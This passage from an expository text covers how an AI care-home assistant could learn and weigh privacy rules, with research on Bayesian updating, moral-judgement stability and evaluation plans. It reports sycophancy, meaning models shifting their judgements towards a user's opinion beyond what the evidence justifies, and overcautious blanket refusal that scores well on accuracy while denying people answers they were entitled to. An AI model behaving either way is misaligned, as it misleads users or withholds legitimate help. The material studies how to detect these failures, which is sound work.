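This method can fail after only two corrections if the people making them disagree. Suppose the care-home assistant answers a daughter's question, and the manager objects that it should have said nothing because the mother had not agreed. The assistant ranks B above C. The next day it says nothing in a similar case, and a nurse objects that it should have answered because the daughter asked. The assistant now ranks C above B as well. Each rule now contradicts and outranks the other, so no proper scenario contains either, and the assistant recognises neither duty in the situation where both people corrected it.

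The pseudocode in both works adds each new ranking without checking for cycles. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. Their proposed automatic judge avoids this problem by giving only consistent feedback.

Dargasz's version also adds implied rankings, so if X outranks Y and Y outranks Z, then X outranks Z. This makes a cycle of rankings worse. Suppose three corrections rank privacy above answering questions, answering questions above serving meals on time, and serving meals on time above privacy. Once the program adds the implied rankings, each rule outranks both of the others, so the assistant can no longer use the rankings to settle a conflict between any two of them.

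Another weakness is that a correction ranks the new rule above every rule the agent was following, relevant or not. If the assistant was also greeting the daughter by name, as the home requires, it now ranks privacy above greetings. These accidental rankings make later cycles more likely. A builder could rank the new rule only above rules that conflicted with it, and have the program send the manager any correction that would complete a cycle.

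Courts have a similar problem, because past decisions may rank the same two reasons in opposite ways. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a rule, which Horty suggested, that a new decision must not add any inconsistency that was not already there. For the care home, suppose the records contain two decisions:

- A next of kin asked about a resident who had not agreed. Staff told her, because she had asked.
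- A relative asked for embarrassing news about a resident who had not agreed. Staff refused, because the resident had not agreed.

A next of kin now asks for embarrassing news without the resident's agreement. The assistant is not permitted to refuse solely because the agreement is missing. That would rank missing agreement above a request from a next of kin, which contradicts the first decision in a new way. The assistant may refuse if it cites both the missing agreement and the embarrassment, or answer if it cites both the request and the relationship. Canavotto proves that some decision is always permitted, despite old contradictions. Here both decisions are permitted, so somebody still has to choose between them.

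### Olson's calculus for changing instructions

Contradictions can also arise when one person changes her mind. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) presents a calculus for inferring what someone currently wants from everything she has said. The calculus records each statement with its time, its context, the behaviour it concerns and whether the speaker called that behaviour obligatory, forbidden or optional. It keeps these statements separate from the beliefs it infers from them, so a later statement can cancel an inference without anyone editing the earlier one.

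The calculus detects conflicts by deriving what each statement implies about more general and more specific behaviour. A prohibition extends to more specific behaviour, so "do not cook" also rules out cooking vegetables. An obligation extends to more general behaviour, so somebody who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Two statements conflict if they apply in the same context and imply incompatible things about the same behaviour.

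Earlier systems often settled such conflicts by preferring the more specific statement, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. Olson proves that recency settles the real conflicts in the calculus. When the more specific statement seems to take precedence regardless of order, the two statements don't actually conflict. For example, "You must cook" and "helping to cook is optional" are compatible, because a person can cook without helping anybody.

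Olson's working version checks only whether an action is permitted. For sensitive information, it forbids anything the speaker has not allowed. His examples include a patient who gives instructions about her medical records.

| First statement | Later statement | What the program may share |
|---|---|---|
| none | You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking | her prescriptions, with him |
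| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking | everything except her prescriptions with him |

In the third row, the order makes no difference. If the patient forbids the program to tell her husband about her prescriptions and a year later says it may share her records, the program still won't tell him. This is a safe default, but if she has changed her mind, she has to withdraw the specific prohibition.

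B and C give opposite verdicts when a relative asks about a resident who has not agreed, so the assistant would follow whichever rule the manager stated last. That makes sense if she has changed her mind, but not if she was only reminding the assistant of an old rule. This part of the theory also covers only one speaker at a time. If the resident says "tell nobody" and the manager later says "answer relatives' questions", the builder has to decide whose statement counts.

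### Acting before the rules are certain

Even after repairing every conflict, the assistant may be unsure which rules the home has. Suppose a resident has agreed that staff may talk to her son, and he asks how she is. Telling him breaks rule A, if the home has that rule, and incurs a loss of 10. Saying nothing breaks rule C, which the assistant takes as certain, and incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 10 × P(A) for telling him and 1 for saying nothing. The table uses the values of P(A) after one silent colleague and after two.

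| | P(A) = 0.17 | P(A) = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of telling | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 1 | 1 |
| Choice with the least expected cost | withhold | tell |
| Choice if the assistant obeys only rules above 0.95 | tell | tell |
| Choice if it samples a rule set | tell 83% of the time | tell 96% of the time |

The threshold is easy to explain and check, but it ignores the stakes. When the probability that A is a rule is 0.17, the assistant acts as if A did not exist, and it would do the same if the loss from breaking A were 1,000. A builder could reverse the threshold, so that the assistant tells only when it is at least 0.95 sure that A is not a rule. The assistant would then withhold at 0.17 and tell at 0.04, but it would be just as cautious about a possible rule on where visitors hang their coats.

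A sampling assistant draws a set of rules according to their probabilities and follows it. This gives it varied experience to learn from, but two sons with the same question could get different answers. At 0.17, its average loss is about 1.6, compared with 1 for always withholding. If it draws a new set too often, it may abandon duties halfway through, as the agents in the apple world did.

The assistant can also use expected cost to decide when to ask the manager. If she knows the answer, asking her when the probability of A is 0.17 reduces the expected cost from 1 to 0.17, because the assistant will then withhold only if A is the rule. When the probability is 0.04, asking reduces the expected cost from 0.4 to 0.04. If interrupting her adds a cost of 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second.

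The weakness of this method is that a very large loss can outweigh almost any low probability. If somebody persuades the builder that breaking A carries a loss of 10,000, the assistant will withhold even when it is 99.9% sure that A is not a rule.

### Comparing costs under different moral views

The costs of 10 and 1 make sense if they measure how seriously the staff take each breach. They are harder to defend if the assistant is uncertain about what is right. One moral view may be that disclosure wrongs the resident whatever its effects, and another that only the welfare of everyone involved matters. Neither view implies how serious its own wrongs are compared with the other's, and there may be no fact about how they compare. If so, an expected cost that adds them together has no clear meaning.

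The assistant can avoid the comparison by acting on the most probable view, but this ignores the stakes and depends on how the builder divides up the views. If A has probability 0.4 and B has 0.6, the assistant follows B. If the builder splits B into two views with probability 0.3 each, one that requires written agreement and one that accepts spoken agreement, A becomes the most probable view without any new evidence.

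Others propose putting every view on the same scale, for example by setting the gap between its best and worst options to 1. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.17 to a view on which only telling is wrong, with severity 10, and 0.83 to a view on which only withholding is wrong, with severity 1. On the original scales, telling has an expected severity of 1.7 and withholding 0.83, so the assistant withholds. On the common scale, telling has 0.17 and withholding 0.83, so it tells. Rescaling treats the views equally but discards any claim that one has more at stake.

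A third reply is that people do make rough comparisons of this kind. The manager may be able to judge how many unanswered questions would be as bad as one wrongful disclosure. Her answer is her own moral judgement, and someone with different values could reject it.

The assistant often doesn't need to know exactly how much worse breaking A is than breaking C. In the son's case, where P(A) is 0.04, telling is the better choice as long as breaking A is less than 25 times as bad as breaking C. In the earlier case, where P(A) was 0.17, the limit is about 6. If a manager thinks breaking A is between 3 and 15 times as bad, that range settles the son's case but not the earlier one.

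## Testing whether a moral learner updates and judges well

In the last example, the care-home assistant withheld news when it gave rule A a probability of 0.17 and passed it on at 0.04. Those choices are only as good as the probabilities behind them, and one sensible answer doesn't show that the probability was sound. A builder who wants to test the assistant has to ask three separate questions:

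- Does it change its beliefs by the right amount when it gets new evidence?
- Do its judgements stay the same when only the wording of a case changes?
- Are its judgements right by some standard outside the assistant?

### Comparing a reported belief with Bayes' rule

If the assistant runs on a language model, the builder can ask it for its probabilities. For example, the hypothesis could be that the home has rule B, and the evidence could be that a colleague objects after a nurse answers a resident's daughter without asking the resident.

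| Question to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the home has rule B? (prior) | 0.40 |
| Suppose it does. How likely is a colleague to object? (likelihood) | 0.60 |
| Suppose it does not. How likely is a colleague to object? (likelihood without B) | 0.10 |
| Suppose a colleague has objected. How likely is rule B? (posterior) | 0.95 |

By Bayes' rule, the first three answers imply a posterior of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.80. The model over-updated, because its own likelihoods make the objection 6 to 1 evidence for B, but it responded as if the evidence were 28.5 to 1. An answer of 0.60 would have been under-updating.

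This test is useful for moral questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But it only checks whether the model is consistent with itself. A model that wrongly thought colleagues object more often when there is no rule would update in the wrong direction, yet it would still pass if it updated by the amount that belief implies.

The way the builder asks also matters. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ask for the probabilities of related events both in one chat and in separate chats, then look for Dutch books. Separate chats are the harder test, because the model cannot see its earlier answers and adjust to them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tell the model that a quadratic rule will score its reported probability p:

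score = 1 − (1 − p)² if the statement is true, and 1 − p² if it is false

Under this rule, honest reporting gets the best expected score. If the model's probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.79, while reporting 1 gives 0.70.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the updates that Bayes' rule requires and the updates models make. The correlation was higher for larger and more capable models. But a model whose updates were always twice as large as they should be would still have a perfect correlation, so a builder should also measure the size of the error.

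Current language models follow Bayes' rule much more closely if they can reason before answering. In tests by Filbry and colleagues, models generally violated the rule without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly when the problem fixed the prior and the likelihoods, and they stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

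So arithmetic should no longer be the main obstacle. But in a care home, nobody gives the model the likelihoods, and it also has to notice the evidence. Even strong models were poor at noticing evidence in NormGym.

### Separating sycophancy from justified updating

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence. For example, a daughter who says that staff may talk to her may know what her mother wants, so the assistant could be right to revise its judgment.

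Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two. They ask language models the four questions above about three kinds of case: how a conversation will end, whether an action is acceptable in a particular country, and whether an action is moral. The moral cases come from the Moral Stories collection. In one, Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the evidence is that she supports three children and cannot take more days off work.

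The model then gives its posterior in three conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt states the evidence as known. In the third-party condition, it says that a named person believes the action is moral because of that evidence. In the user condition, it replaces the name with "I".

Atwell and colleagues measure each shift as a change in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A change of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5. They also measure Bayesian error, the root-mean-square gap between the reported posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives.

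| Model | Bayesian error, neutral | Shift from neutral to third party | Further shift when the user holds the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.31 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model moved further towards an opinion when the user held it. The results pool the three kinds of case, so they don't show whether moral judgements are especially vulnerable. The models are also small or old by current standards, so a builder should reuse the method rather than rely on these scores.

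Stating the user's opinion changed the average Bayesian error very little, by between −0.03 and 0.06. It pushed models that were already too confident further from the correct posterior and moved overly cautious ones closer to it, but the cautious models improved by deferring to the user, not by reasoning better. A builder who looked only at the average error would therefore miss the sycophancy.

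The third-party and user conditions differ only in the speaker, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing the neutral and third-party conditions, where a known fact also becomes somebody's claim. The correct posterior in this test leaves out the opinion, so a model that gives a well-informed user's opinion its proper weight still counts as making an error.

A builder can fix this by also asking for the likelihood of the opinion. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.40 that the mother agreed. It thinks there is a 0.95 probability that the daughter would say her mother agreed if this were true, and a 0.60 probability if it were not, since she wants the news either way. Her statement should then raise the assistant's probability that the mother agreed to 0.51. If the assistant raises it to 0.80 instead, the increase beyond 0.51 is unjustified deference.

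Atwell and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on its own most Bayes-consistent answers, with the same target answer in all three conditions. Bayesian error fell, and the extra effect of the user's opinion dropped from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. In the care home, such a model might keep its answer when a daughter states her own view but change it when she quotes her brother's.

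### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a different teacher, an ordinary program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user preferred. Over five rounds, the assistant should work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The program can calculate this exactly because there are only 624 possible users.

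After five rounds, that program chose correctly 81% of the time on sets of flights it had not seen. Most untrained language models barely improved after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of them in two ways. One version imitated an assistant that always knew the right flight, and the other imitated the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
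|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program's guesses were right only 58% of the time after one round, yet they made better training data than the right answers. A likely reason is that the guesses show what a learner should conclude from limited evidence. Examples in which the assistant picks the right flight before it has seen any choices don't show this.

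The skill carried over to tasks outside the training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. With human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, the Bayesian-trained models did better than the exact program.

Applying this to moral rules requires a teacher, here an exact Bayesian learner, with the right candidate rules and likelihoods. A builder could simulate many care homes, each with a known rule, and train a model to imitate this teacher. The model would also learn the simulation's assumptions, such as how often staff object to a breach.

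### Bayesian beliefs or only Bayesian choices

A model could imitate a Bayesian's choices without forming the beliefs that lead to them. One assistant might refuse to answer a daughter's question because it has concluded that the home requires consent, while another might refuse because the question resembles others it has refused before. The two would behave alike until an unfamiliar case came up.

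In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to Qiu and colleagues' Gemma models. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. From the middle layers on, the probes could recover the beliefs an exact Bayesian would hold about the user's preferences, and they were more accurate in the Bayesian-trained model than in the one trained on right answers.

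A probe may find a belief that has no effect on the model's choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore inserted the internal activity associated with a particular belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when a Bayesian's would and stayed the same otherwise. They also fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, to see how well the model could have done with the beliefs it had.

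| Test | Bayesian-trained | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the exact Bayesian | 84% | 69% |
| Right response to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Same recommendation, using the exact formula on the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The Bayesian-trained model gained only about 2 points from the exact formula, so it was already making nearly the best use of its beliefs. The other model gained 9 points, which means it held useful information that it didn't use in its recommendations. It also scored barely above chance on a test of how it responded to inserted beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues gave it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs, its score on that test rose from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%.

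They conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is only partly a Bayesian decision maker. An insertion had to cover many words and several layers to have any effect, so the beliefs seem to be spread widely through the network, and the probes may capture only part of them.

### Checking that the assistant acts on its beliefs

A builder who rents a commercial model can compare its reported beliefs with its choices, even without access to its internals. Sun and colleagues split the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the reported belief instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the extra loss from the model's actual choice compared with the best choice given its reported belief.

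Suppose the correct probability of rule A is 0.17. With the earlier losses of 10 for breaking A and 1 for withholding news, telling has an expected loss of 1.7 and withholding has a loss of 1.

| Reported probability of A | Action | Belief loss | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | tells | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.17 | tells | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | withholds | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The assistant in the last row makes the right choice despite its belief, and a test that recorded only actions would pass it.

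Sun and colleagues applied this to problems where a model had to estimate a probability from a table of past cases. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors of either kind when they reasoned first. Harder tables produced mainly belief loss. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on simple tables, and it still chose the wrong action more than 10% of the time when the prompt gave it the probability.

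Training a model's beliefs did not reliably improve its decisions, or vice versa. A small model Sun and colleagues rewarded only for accurate beliefs made smaller gains in its decisions, and one they rewarded only for good decisions barely improved its beliefs. If the manager plans to review the assistant's stated probabilities, the builder has to train and test these probabilities as well as the assistant's choices.

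### Rewording the case

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested stability on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. They had one language model rewrite each post without altering the conflict, and asked four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was to blame.

When models judged identical text more than once, their verdicts differed in 4 to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range for unchanged text. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

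The way the question was asked affected the verdicts most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model explained itself before its verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether it received any instructions. A model gave the same verdict under all three variations in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that disagreement may come from sorting free-form advice into fixed categories, since two people who did this by hand agreed only 66% of the time.

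All four models are old, so newer ones may have different rates. Who narrates a case can also be evidence about what happened, because people tend to leave out facts that make them look bad. For the care home, the builder should therefore write down the facts first and check that every version of a case includes them all.

### Consistency without better judgement

If unstable verdicts are a fault, it's tempting to train a model until its verdicts are stable. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, report what happened when they trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas:

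1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A solver confirmed for 156 of them that a person could fulfil either duty but not both.
2. The small model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, writing eight answers each time.
3. The same model compared every pair of answers for the quality of the argument, in both orders. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
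4. Training made the winning kinds of answer more likely.

They then tested the model on other material. For comparison, they also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Takes the narrator's side, whoever narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
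| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no matched test |

The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it was just as sycophantic and slightly worse at fables. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. The examples reduced flips and sycophancy but made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing.

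The framing figures are the least certain because the model scored its own answers. When a larger model did the scoring, the rates were 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rates rose under both scorers, but their levels differed.

An assistant's verdicts can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Suppose that in 14 of 100 cases with two options, the assistant is right when the options appear in one order and wrong when they are reversed. If training settles 7 of these cases on the right answer and 7 on the wrong one, the order no longer affects the verdicts, but accuracy stays the same.

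If every case has one right answer, a 14% flip rate means that at least 7% of the verdicts are wrong. But even with a flip rate of zero, any number of verdicts could be wrong, so a builder who rewards consistency needs a separate reward for correctness.

The gain in consistency may also be narrow. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on which argument came first in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

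De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed that consistency can improve without better judgement, but they tested one small model and ran each version of the training only once, so their study can't show how often this happens. They rewarded argument quality rather than consistency, which makes the study indirect evidence about consistency as a training target. The model also judged its own arguments, and a larger or independent judge might have rewarded better ones. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgement.

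### A test plan for the care-home assistant

The builder first needs an outside standard to test the assistant against. For the home's norm, this can be a set of cases that the manager and residents have already settled and the assistant has never seen. The builder can also simulate a home and choose its rule, so that the correct posterior after each event is known exactly. No such standard exists for what is morally right, so the best substitute is to collect verdicts from residents, relatives and staff separately and see where the assistant disagrees with each group.

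| Test | What to measure | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated home with a known rule | Gap between the assistant's posterior and the exact one after each event | Learning too fast or too slowly, or ignoring uneventful evidence | Real staff behaving unlike simulated staff |
| The four probability questions, in separate chats | Reported posterior minus the one Bayes' rule gives | Over-updating and under-updating | Likelihoods that are wrong but used consistently |
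| One opinion from a nurse, a relative and the user | Shift beyond what each speaker's reliability justifies | Sycophancy | Wrong estimates of reliability |
| Decisions with stated costs | Belief loss and residual, separately | Actions that ignore the assistant's own beliefs | Costs that are themselves wrong |
| Reworded and reordered cases | Flips beyond the rate for identical text | Dependence on wording, order or narrator | Stable mistakes |
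| Settled cases the assistant has not seen | Wrongful disclosures and wrongful refusals, separately | Wrong rules, or rules with the wrong scope | Mistakes that everybody in the home shares |

The last test needs separate counts of wrongful disclosures and wrongful refusals, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If residents had not agreed to disclosure in 80 of 100 settled cases, an assistant that always refuses would score 80%, which looks respectable. It would make no wrongful disclosures, but it would wrongly refuse in all 20 cases where residents had agreed.

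Small samples can mislead. With 100 reworded cases, a flip rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a later result of 7% might be partly luck. If the assistant makes no wrongful disclosures in 100 cases where it should refuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At 50 such calls a day, that would mean one or two breaches of residents' privacy daily. Three hundred cases without a breach would lower the upper limit to about 1%. The builder would have to run them again whenever the manager edits a rule or the supplier changes the model.
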